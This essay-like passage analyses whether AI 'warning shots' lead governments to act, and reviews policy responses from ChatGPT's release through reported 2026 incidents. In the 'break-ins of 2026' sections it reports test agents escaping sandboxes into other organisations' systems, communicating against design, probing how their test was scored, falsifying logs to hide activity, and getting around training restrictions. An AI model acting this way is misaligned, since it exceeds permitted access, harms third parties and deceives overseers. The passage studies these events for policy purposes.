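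In replies to Soares, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland estimated the probability of each step in the argument. Larsen put the chance of a warning shot at less than 10%. If one came, he thought there was an 80% chance that people would put more resources into safety and become more cautious, and a 70% chance that this would be enough, which makes less than 6% overall. Lifland thought at least one warning shot was 75% likely. He then gave a 50% chance that people working on AI safety would have a good plan ready, a 35% chance that they would have the influence to get it carried out, and a 5% chance that the plan would turn a disaster into a good outcome. Multiplied together, his estimates come to 0.66%.

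Larsen and Lifland both said they were writing quickly, and they were estimating whether AI would go well, not whether states would sign an agreement. Their low totals are less useful than their reasons, which were nearly opposite. Larsen doubted that the warning would come. If the incidents of 2026 count as warning shots, that doubt now looks mistaken, and the later steps matter more. Lifland's largest doubt was whether a plan would help even if people carried it out.

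### Would the response help?

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. Most Americans had been vaguely aware of Soviet advances, including a test of a long-range missile that August, but not very alarmed by them. An American admiral, Rawson Bennett, dismissed the satellite as a hunk of iron that almost anyone could launch, but the public was frightened, because a country that could put a satellite into orbit might also be able to send a nuclear warhead to the United States.

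The United States responded to Sputnik quickly and seriously. Within a year Congress had created NASA and passed a law that put large sums into education. By 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, had tripled. Sputnik came in time, everyone knew who had launched it, and the government acted. But it did so by spending more and competing harder, and a treaty limiting weapons in space took almost ten more years.

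Sputnik hurt nobody and showed that a rival was ahead, so it is an imperfect comparison for an AI accident, which would show that the technology can harm the country that built it. But an AI accident can also raise fears about a rival. When AI agents break out of a test and into another company's servers, a safety researcher sees a loss of control, while a general may see a weapon and wonder whether China has one.

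Fear of AI could speed up a race. According to the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a warning shot accelerates development if the players think they are more likely than their rival to avoid a catastrophe. Suppose a government believes that its own AGI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 20% chance. Letting the rival go first would then add 10 percentage points of risk. If a warning shot convinces the government that a catastrophe would be twice as bad as it had thought, that added risk does twice the expected harm, so the government has more reason to get there first. The rival may likewise believe that its own AGI would be safer. Both would be better off with an agreement to stop, but only if each trusted the other to keep it.

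Companies could also present more AI as the remedy. After a cyberattack, they could say that defenders need stronger models. This argument could be honest, and it would be harder for a government to reject because AI does help people find and fix weaknesses in software.

Matthew Barnett worried more that governments would rush into bad rules than that they would do nothing. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law that had strong support from both parties. It banned people from getting around digital locks even to use the material legally, and some critics say this discouraged research on cryptography. An AI law could likewise burden harmless uses and do little about loss of control.

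Accidents can help engineers even when politicians respond badly, and one reader of Elmore's essay argued that this is their main value. Aircraft, for example, become safer because investigators study each crash in detail. In their online resources, Soares and Yudkowsky use the 1967 Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts, to argue that AI companies can't yet learn from accidents in this way. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft. They traced the fire to a probable cause, wiring with worn insulation near a leaking coolant line, and six of the next seven missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. Nobody can trace an AI's behaviour to a particular part in this way. Chatbots were still flattering users in August 2025, months after publicity about flattery that had led vulnerable users into delusions. The contrast seems fair for now, although better methods for looking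 inside models would weaken it.

A government can also restrain AI while racing to develop it. Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2* quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying after the Hugging Face attack that America needs to win the AI race, but that doing so with no guardrails is the wrong model. Such a policy might improve testing at home without leading to any agreement with China.

### Is a disaster needed?

In his August 2026 essay *Warning Shots: A Theory*, Krueger argues that people who wait for a catastrophe are comparing AI with the wrong dangers. With other dangers, politicians could usually wait for a disaster because their own lives weren't clearly at risk, and some may have preferred not to act until a public outcry forced them to. But he thinks a single AI incident could kill everyone, including politicians, and might come without warning. He expects that leaders would treat this risk as seriously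 as a possible war with a rival power if they understood it.

He also reports that people's concern has grown steadily over the 15 or more years he has followed the subject, and very quickly since the start of 2026. He thinks most people do care but aren't paying attention or don't understand the situation. Job losses, public statements and less harmful incidents could change that. People also get worked up about things that matter much less, which suggests that deaths aren't needed to make them take AI seriously.

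His best comparison is nuclear weapons. Governments understood what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had exploded one, and after the war both superpowers said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament. In his account, they just couldn't agree on the details.

The example supports only part of his argument. Governments did understand the danger early, but they responded by building the bomb. They couldn't agree on who would have to give up their weapons or their secrecy first, which is also the main obstacle to an AI treaty. American and Soviet leaders then lived for decades knowing that a nuclear war would probably kill them. They negotiated some limits but kept thousands of warheads, so leaders may take a threat to their own lives seriously and still not trust their rivals.

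One reader of Krueger's essay objected that most beliefs are partly emotional and change in response to visceral experiences rather than arguments about a future danger. This seems true of many people, including leaders. But the reader added that the experience doesn't have to be of a real event, and could come from a film, a detailed scenario or even a video game.

A leader can feel a danger strongly without a city being destroyed first. In October 1983 President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. Four years later he signed the treaty on ground-launched missiles. The film can't have contributed much to the treaty, because talks on those missiles had begun before he saw it, and he had disliked nuclear weapons for years.

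Real events can also be visceral and harmless. Elmore had studied enough linguistics to believe that holding a conversation would be very hard for a machine. When she saw ChatGPT do it, she left her job in another field and founded PauseAI US within months. Hundreds of millions of people have seen the same thing, and most have carried on as before. She attributes her different reaction to what she already believed, which she compares to a row of dominoes that ChatGPT only had to tip over.

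### Preparing for one

Elmore argues that the effect of a warning shot depends mostly on how well people prepare for it. She would teach the public a general view, that companies should pause when they don't understand what they are building, rather than a particular story about how things go wrong. People who learn one story may take it as a prediction and fail to recognise a different disaster. She also says that the benefit will be directly proportional to the preparation. That is too strong, since a large enough accident would alarm people who had never heard of PauseAI, and a small one might be forgotten however well campaigners had prepared.

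Someone can also write the agreement in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one that would cover all the relevant companies and governments. The guidelines that sped up the Chernobyl conventions required little of anyone. If the only AI draft is for a complete halt, governments that want something milder will have to start from nothing while public attention lasts. It would be safer to have several drafts, from a duty to report incidents up to a halt, with the stricter ones built on the same inspections as the milder ones.

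Drafts are of little use if governments can no longer carry them out. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett therefore urges governments to act now to keep the option of restraining AI, which he thinks they could do at fairly small cost. Governments could agree to this more easily than to a halt, because they wouldn't first have to decide whether AI is too dangerous to build.

Governments may not have to agree on the odds of a disaster either. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) proposes that they plan around the capabilities they would need in a crisis rather than the most likely forecast. Suppose one minister thinks there is a 1% chance of a serious loss of control within five years, and another thinks it is 20%. Both might still want a list of the largest data centres and the phone number of someone at each who can switch it off. The paper tentatively finds that a government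 could start preparing without agreeing on the odds, if the same preparations turn out to suit very different views of the risk.

Current plans have large gaps. Britain's national risk register treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a slow and continuing one, so only one official process there covers a sudden AI emergency, according to the same paper. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a finding by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that governments are underprepared for a major AI incident in the next one to three years. The paper suggests that companies share their own studies of what could go wrong so that officials can rehearse a response. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) refers to plans made outside government by the research organisations RAND and Apollo Research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A*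 (2026) describes a framework for tracking signs of lost control and alerting policymakers before the point of no return.

China has also begun to prepare for AI emergencies. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as things to monitor and prevent. Later that year, an official Chinese framework on AI safety added preventing loss of control to its principles. Including AI incidents in the plan doesn't show that anyone has practised responding to one. But if both governments already have officials responsible for such an emergency, those officials could at least meet before one happens.

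*Preparing for a warning shot* compares deciding in advance to choosing rules before you know whom they will favour. Being fair is harder once you know which company caused the accident, or that your own country is ahead. The post also quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that much stronger action would need stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. Someone could ask him, and ministers who say similar things, to describe that evidence now, much as governments could agree on thresholds in advance.

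### Hoping for harm

Many people have told Krueger that they hope for a warning shot, which he finds grim. Elmore says she will never hope for a disaster, because she is trying to prevent disasters. She calls such hopes callous and thinks they distract people from persuading others.

If the only choice were between an accident that killed a thousand people and a later one that killed everybody, anyone would choose the first. That preference is defensible, though it is close to the thought Elmore condemns. But nobody faces that choice, because the accident might change nothing and governments might act without it, so a person can consistently hope for neither. One of her readers suggested hoping instead for "windows of opportunity", meaning moments when the public and policymakers are unusually attentive for whatever reason. Elmore replied that she saw no conflict between this and her essay,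 as long as people did the groundwork.

The hope that alarm will be useful could also give campaigners a motive to present an ambiguous test result as a frightening one. *Preparing for a warning shot* mentions suspicions that this has happened already, and one of its readers worried that the AI safety community can make only so many alarming claims before people stop listening. The post says that any serious work on the subject should discourage people from manufacturing warning shots.

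Suppose a tester finds a fault in an AI system that could kill patients in a few dozen hospitals. If she believes that only deaths will make governments negotiate, she has a terrible reason to say nothing. She should still report the fault. Her report would tell officials what had gone wrong, which they might never learn from a disaster like the one in Elmore's example, though they might still ignore it because nobody had died.

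## What governments did after AI shocks, 2022 to 2026

Several AI shocks have already happened, so we can compare these predictions with what governments did. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 hurt nobody but showed millions of people what AI could do. In the summer of 2026, people learned that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Governments responded to both mostly with talks and voluntary pledges. Domestic laws took longer, and no treaty yet limits how powerful AI systems may be.

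### The year after ChatGPT

Italy was one of the first countries to take legal action, four months after ChatGPT's release. On 31 March 2023, its data protection authority blocked the service over OpenAI's collection of personal data and failure to check users' ages. OpenAI made some changes, and ChatGPT was back within a month. In July, China published binding rules that required public chatbots, among other things, to respect "core socialist values". Both governments were applying existing concerns to a new product, and neither was mainly worried about losing control of it.

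In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused and no government imposed a moratorium. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but didn't ask AI companies to stop doing anything.

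In 2023, governments responded to concerns about advanced AI but did not pause its development. In June the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety, which took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and promised further meetings and shared research. Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. President Biden had obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies in July, and his executive order in October required developers of very large models to report their safety tests to the government.

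The strongest response was the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission had already proposed in April 2021. Its draft rules depended mainly on what a system was for, so an AI that sorted job applications would face stricter duties than one that recommended films. This did not fit a chatbot that could do both. Governments had started discussing how to regulate such general-purpose systems before ChatGPT, but its success made the question much harder to put off. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the underlying models until late in the talks. The deal of December 2023 included binding rules anyway, and developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code published in July 2025 to help companies comply lists loss of control among those risks.

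This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows quite well. The shock changed a bill already halfway through the process, much as thalidomide had changed Kefauver's drug bill. A new bill would have taken the EU several more years.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU, opened a legally binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it that day. The convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not restrict what anyone may build. It exempts national security and lets each country decide how to apply it to private companies. A forecast of "a legally binding international agreement on AI within two years of ChatGPT" could be counted as correct because of this convention, although preparations for it had begun before ChatGPT existed.

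### The retreat

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, went further than Bletchley in that 16 companies promised to set their own limits for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those limits. A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about dangers without retaliation from their employers.

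By February 2025, governments were putting less emphasis on AI safety. President Trump had revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Vice President JD Vance told the third summit, in Paris, that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The summits also dropped "safety" from their names, going from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The EU delayed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, but not the separate duties for the largest models.

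In January 2025, in the middle of this retreat, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and seemed to have cost much less. On 27 January the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American companies to compete harder, and his administration titled the national AI plan it published that July "Winning the Race". Italy blocked DeepSeek's app over data protection, as it had blocked ChatGPT. Overall, the reaction was closer to the one after Sputnik, which led to a race, than to the one after Chernobyl, which led to safety agreements.

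Attention after ChatGPT therefore lasted about two years at most. Downs would have expected much of it to fade and some of the new institutions to survive. They did survive, with different names and slightly different jobs. Some American states also kept legislating. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents.

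### The break-ins of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that the intruders were probably its own agents, which it had been testing on hacking tasks. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, which they were not supposed to be able to do, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. According to VOA, an international broadcaster funded by the American government, Reuters reported that the agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

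An earlier intrusion came to light only afterwards. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The delay matters for the argument about whether warnings come in time, because the intrusion could not alarm anyone until somebody announced it.

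Anthropic was involved as well as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, starting in April.

None of these incidents killed anyone, and all of them happened while companies were training or testing models. They still meet the definition of a warning shot because they caused some harm and showed that AI systems could act in ways their operators didn't intend and beyond the limits of a test. They are weaker evidence about whether a company could lose control permanently, because in each case people eventually found out and stopped the systems.

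### Companies acted first

On 18 August, about a month after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused more of its work after another agent got around restrictions on a training run. The company later shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

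These pauses were short and partial, and each company decided for itself when to start again. Still, an embarrassing incident led OpenAI to pause within weeks, whereas a 2023 letter with more than 30,000 signatures did not get any leading company to pause. This is some evidence for the view of Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, who had hoped that a warning shot would mainly change companies. But OpenAI also had strong selfish reasons to stop. Its agents had attacked another company, it needed to find out how, and a repeat could have brought lawsuits.

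On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the call for pacing and promised that OpenAI would admit them too. No company promised to slow down even if its rivals did not.

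### September's declarations

On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). "Frontier" models are the most advanced at a given time. The call asks companies for mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and for independent evaluation. It asks governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks members of the United Nations to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when AI reaches certain capability levels. Støre compared this body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (News, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026).

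Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that 22 leaders endorsed the call, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France had not endorsed it at launch. The text created no new body and did not specify which capabilities would trigger a meeting. Without the United States and China, whose companies lead in AI, the proposal had the same weakness as Baruch's plan for atomic energy, which lacked Soviet support.

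Four days later, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had adopted "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what one government would tell the other.

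On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. Biden had obtained broadly similar voluntary promises three years earlier, about eight months after ChatGPT. The accord came two and a half months after the Hugging Face disclosure, so this response was faster but no closer to a binding agreement.

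### How an incident channel would have to work

Of these responses, the channel is most like the steps states took after earlier disasters, such as the 1963 hotline and the convention on nuclear accidents that followed Chernobyl. It also shows that a channel still takes a lot of work to set up after it is announced.

If the agent that entered the Australian health service had entered a Chinese one instead, OpenAI would first have had to notice the intrusion and tell the American government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. An American official would then have had to decide whether the intrusion was serious enough to pass on to China, given that the agent had apparently read nobody's medical records. The two governments need an agreed threshold for that decision.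 Finally, someone in Beijing with the technical knowledge to understand the message would have had to receive it and believe that the intrusion was an accident.

Experts whom VOA interviewed expected different thresholds. Triolo thought unauthorised access by an autonomous agent would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The hypothetical Chinese case would require a call under Triolo's threshold but might not under Chan's. Chan's narrower threshold is easier to agree on, but it would leave out the near misses that give the earliest warning.

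By mid-November the channel was still not working. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports, citing Reuters' sources, that the two governments had so far relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The drafters of the Chernobyl conventions had an easier start because they could copy guidelines and everyone already understood roughly what a nuclear accident was.

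### The Paris declaration

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers in Paris and by video. The signatories of the resulting declaration promised to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, publish non-sensitive findings, and share information about serious incidents. Developers promised to create ways to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which the employees' letter had asked companies to provide 29 months earlier.

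The French presidency, as host, published the text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), but other governments call it a declaration. Sources disagree about who signed. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), lists nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. The day after the meeting, Stanciuc (2026) counted six countries and ten companies in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Some governments may have added their names later. Hugging Face and OpenAI both signed, four months after one of them had found the other's agents in its systems.

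The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, rightly called the text weak, since it sets no shared limit on acceptable risk. Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* adds that the text has no penalties or compulsory deadlines, and that no international authority could order a company to suspend a model, so each company would have to decide for itself whether to use its shutdown mechanisms.

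Some of the wording is also softer than it first appears. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", so a company that already limits evaluators' access could continue to do so and say it is keeping its promise. The signatories "recognize the value" of better arrangements for incident reports and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, so a government could set up nothing without breaking its word.

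### What happened in Shenzhen

In the September agreement, the United States and China had promised to hold another exchange by November. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that a dialogue in Shenzhen would cover ways to test advanced models and a direct channel for warnings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the two governments had not announced a separate date for the dialogue.

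Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and discussed AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said it must always remain under human control. The next day Trump said in Washington that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes the trip as producing more agreements to keep talking than concrete changes.

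The leaders' exchange took place, but it is much less certain that the officials' dialogue also met as a body. Reports from the days around the summit describe no separate session, agreed test method or threshold for using the channel. A forecast that "the US-China AI dialogue will meet in November" would count as correct only under a lenient reading.

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The agreement became public only because he mentioned it. According to VOA, neither government included it in any written statement after the talks.

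The 2026 understanding had a narrower but firmer precedent. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The 2026 understanding seems to cover all military decisions, but "involved" could mean as little as an officer having one minute to approve fifty targets chosen by a machine. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He expects fatal mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", and would prefer that governments work out the dangerous scenarios beforehand.

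Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in December, and Britain has proposed a "Manchester accord" for its G20 presidency in 2027.

The table counts from the release of ChatGPT for the first four responses and from Hugging Face's disclosure for the rest.

| Response | Time after the event | What kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Italy blocks ChatGPT | 4 months | Domestic law, applied for a month |
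| Bletchley declaration | 11 months | Talks |
| Political deal on the EU's AI Act | 12 months | Domestic law |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 months | Binding agreement, on human rights |
| OpenAI announces a pause | 1 month | One company's own decision |
| Finnish and Norwegian call | 2 months | Non-binding appeal |
| US-China dialogue and channel | 2 months | Talks |
| White House accord | 2½ months | Voluntary pledge |
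| Paris declaration | 4 months | Voluntary pledge |
| Trump-Xi understanding on military decisions | 4 months | Unwritten |

The comparison is a little unfair to governments in 2026, because laws and treaties take time and only four months had passed. Governments had done even less four months after ChatGPT's release. They may have moved faster in 2026 because they were more alarmed, but they also had institutes, earlier pledges and regular summits, none of which existed in 2022.

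### What caused these responses

The 2026 break-ins happened while AI was becoming much more capable, the heads of the leading companies were asking for a slower pace, and several large meetings were already scheduled. The UN General Assembly meets every September, the Paris Peace Forum opened on the day of Macron's meeting, and Trump and Xi had planned to meet repeatedly that year.

Work on a US-China arrangement also began before the break-ins. American and Chinese officials first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the news site NOTUS reported that Bessent had promised a protocol between the two countries on AI safety, including who gets to use the technology. The promise had led to nothing by September. Stan pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) that the presidents had signed nothing on AI in May. When the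 teams met again before the September summit, they discussed AI as part of trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

The same two governments discussed AI guardrails before the July incident without agreeing on anything, then agreed on a channel when they talked again afterwards. This sequence is consistent with the incident having helped, but also with officials having needed four months to finish what they had begun in May.

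The break-ins could have made the channel much more likely, even though we can't tell from the agreement alone whether they produced it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a channel by September was 30% without the break-ins and 60% with them. The break-ins then doubled the chance, but half of that 60% would have been there anyway. Even after seeing the channel agreed, we should therefore think there was about an even chance that it would have happened without them.

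The Finnish and Norwegian call mentions AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities, so the incidents were at least part of the public case for it. But Støre told a Norwegian news outlet that the initiative responded to concerns voiced by people from AI companies. These causes may not be separate, because the incidents had also given company leaders evidence for their concerns. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called "runaway artificial intelligence" one of three existential threats on 16 September. The other two were the climate crisis and deepening inequality. Guterres has warned about AI for years.

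The content of the agreements is better evidence of what prompted them than anyone's stated motives. The Paris text includes requests for shutdown mechanisms during training and internal use, and for reports of "AI control incidents". These requests fit the incidents at Hugging Face and in Australia, where the agents escaped from tests and no customer was involved. Without that summer's events, the November meeting in Paris would probably still have produced some declaration, but it seems much less likely that the declaration would have contained those phrases.

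The Shenzhen talks have still more possible causes. Trump announced the joint guardrails just after his party lost the midterm elections and while he was under pressure over growing technical outages in the United States, which led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Any of these might have made him want to appear careful about AI.

### Guardrails from a president who won't slow down

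Trump's position is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that incidents lead to restraint. At the APEC summit he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called the technology almost completely good, with some bad elements that people had to watch. The next day he announced guardrails with China. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Global Times, 2026) reports that he said "whoever wins SI wins" at the same press conference.

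The Trump administration's other decisions that month were mostly aimed at winning the AI race. On 15 November the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, a move Beijing opposed. Trump also said he would stop American companies from building data centres abroad.

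Trump accepted measures that reduce the risk of a misunderstanding with China and rejected those that would make the United States lose its lead. An incident channel doesn't slow anyone's AI development, and a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions isn't much of a constraint as long as nobody checks it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed. He explained that the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

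Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing quoted by Global Times, described the American aim as managing the risks jointly while keeping the advantage. China has little reason to want the United States to keep its advantage, but it may still agree to manage the risks jointly, because an uncontrolled American AI agent in a Chinese hospital would be a problem for Beijing whichever country leads in AI.

### How the fire-alarm theory did

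Yudkowsky predicted that no event before AGI would make everyone agree it was time to act, and nothing in this record contradicts him. Hundreds of AI agents broke out of a test and attacked a real company, and four months later the American president described the technology as almost completely good. The agents' developer accepted that the attack had happened, so the disagreement wasn't about the facts. Yudkowsky also doubted that one more warning would make governments that were making many mistakes suddenly do everything right, and it did not.

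His explanation has held up less well. If fear of looking foolish were still the main obstacle, 22 leaders would probably not have signed a call for control of AI, and the UN secretary-general would probably not have used the word "existential" in public. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, which had not signed the Paris declaration, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control to superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called for a ban on building superintelligence. A politician who said that in 2017 would have risked ridicule, but by late 2026 it was a minority position that an ambitious person could hold.

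Grace's account of gradual escalation fits these events better. Researchers spoke first, then company heads, then the leaders of mid-sized countries. Britain and France were not on the September list but signed in Paris seven weeks later. Each signature may have made the next one easier, as in a threshold model. Or it may only be that Macron preferred a text of his own and Britain found that text easier to sign. The United States and China did not sign either text.

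Rivalry seems to have kept them out more than embarrassment did. The people in the smoke-filled room experiment were not rivals in this way, because none of them would gain by being the last to leave. If the American and Chinese governments each became certain that the other was privately afraid of AI, their fear would be common knowledge, as Yudkowsky's fire alarm requires, but each would still need to verify that the other had stopped training.

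## Forecasting when concern and agreement will come

Anyone forecasting concern or agreement has to settle details such as dates and who must take part before choosing a probability. In September 2026, the White House announced that the next exchange in the US-China dialogue on AI would take place "by November 2026". The Chinese government's version read "in November 2026", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). A meeting on 30 October would have met the White House's wording but not the Chinese government's, and neither version specified who had to attend.

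### Questions that someone can score

Exact versions of a vague forecast give up some of its meaning in exchange for a clear answer.

| Vague forecast | A more exact form | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public will take AI seriously | At least 5% of US adults name AI or technology as the country's most important problem in a Gallup poll before 2029 | People who fear AI but name the cost of living |
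| Governments will take AI seriously | The US Congress passes a law before 2029 requiring outside safety tests before companies release their most powerful models | Executive orders, state laws and other countries |
| The US and China will agree on AI | Both ratify a treaty before 2031 that limits how powerful a system anyone may train | Incident channels and unwritten understandings |
| There will be a warning shot | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before 2031 | Break-ins that hurt nobody, like those of 2026 |
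| AI companies will slow down | The leading companies agree to stop advancing AI for at least a month before 2029 | A company that pauses alone |

The threshold for a warning shot comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports a survey of AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The definition of a slowdown is close to one on Manifold (2025), a site where people bet play money on future events. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 would not count as a slowdown, because they were not part of an agreement between companies.

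A precisely worded question can exclude an event that most people would count. The institute asked when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't meet the criterion because Anthropic had already released both models.

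In early December 2025, forecasters in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a 1% chance that the US would enact a federal law before 2026 that "substantively regulates or authorizes regulation of" AI systems or their development. That May, President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, which makes websites remove intimate images posted without consent, including ones made with AI. The forecasters evidently didn't think this law regulated AI systems. If the question had been whether Congress would pass a law dealing with AI in 2025, the answer could have been yes.

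*AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council", a group of people who would judge the outcomes of questions that are hard to word precisely. The council could decide, for example, whether the June order was a serious restriction. But forecasters would then have to predict how the council would rule as well as what governments would do.

### Extending the polls

Poll results are usually close to the previous ones, so a good guess is that about 51% of Americans will tell Pew next summer that they are more concerned than excited about AI. But this method would have missed the jump in 2023 and will miss any future jump.

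Forecasting that a rise will continue is riskier. Opposition to local data centres went from 65% to 72% during 2026, and a straight line through those figures would pass 100% by 2030. A fast rise can also start from a low level. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI had gained more importance in a year than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39.

One forecast of how important the public will consider AI has been properly scored. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 people predicted what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The share was about 0.4% when they answered. Their median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%, so predicting no change would have been much more accurate.

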